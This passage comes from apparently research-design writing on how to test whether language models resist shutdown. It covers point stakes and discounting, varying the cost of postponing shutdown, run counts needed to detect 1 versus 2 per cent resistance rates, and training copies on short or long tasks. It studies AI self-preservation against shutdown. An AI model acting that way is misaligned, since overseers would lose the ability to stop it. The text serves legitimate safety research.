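The figures are the same for both lengths, so any effect of length would need another explanation, such as discounting. If an agent received its points on completion, had no second list and discounted by 1 per cent per invoice, its stake halfway through would be 96 points on the short list and 61 on the long one. A longer list could also lower the model's chance of success or make it forget its instructions. The researchers would therefore have to measure the success rate in each version and keep the amount of text before the shutdown request the same.

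Researchers could measure how strong a model's reason to stay on is by letting it give up a stated number of points to postpone a shutdown, and varying that number between runs. They would also need to test versions with and without a clear statement that shutdown has priority, and give the model a way to verify the request. Otherwise they might mistake the model's confusion or suspicion for a reason to stay on.

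Comparing rates of rare behaviour requires many runs. If a model resisted shutdown in 1 per cent of runs of one version and 2 per cent of runs of another, researchers would need about 2,300 independent runs of each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Eight versions would require about 18,500 runs, fewer than a third of the number of trials in *ShutdownMod*.

Describing points in a prompt would test how a model responds to stated payoffs, but not how the length of its training tasks shaped its goals. To test that, researchers would have to train copies of one model on short or long tasks, with each reward schedule and with or without later tasks, and then give every copy the same shutdown request. If copies that had submitted their work resisted only when more tasks followed, the result would support the bounded-task view. If they also resisted when nothing followed,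 they might doubt that their score was final or value staying operational for its own sake. Showing them a confirmed final score before the request would help distinguish these two explanations.
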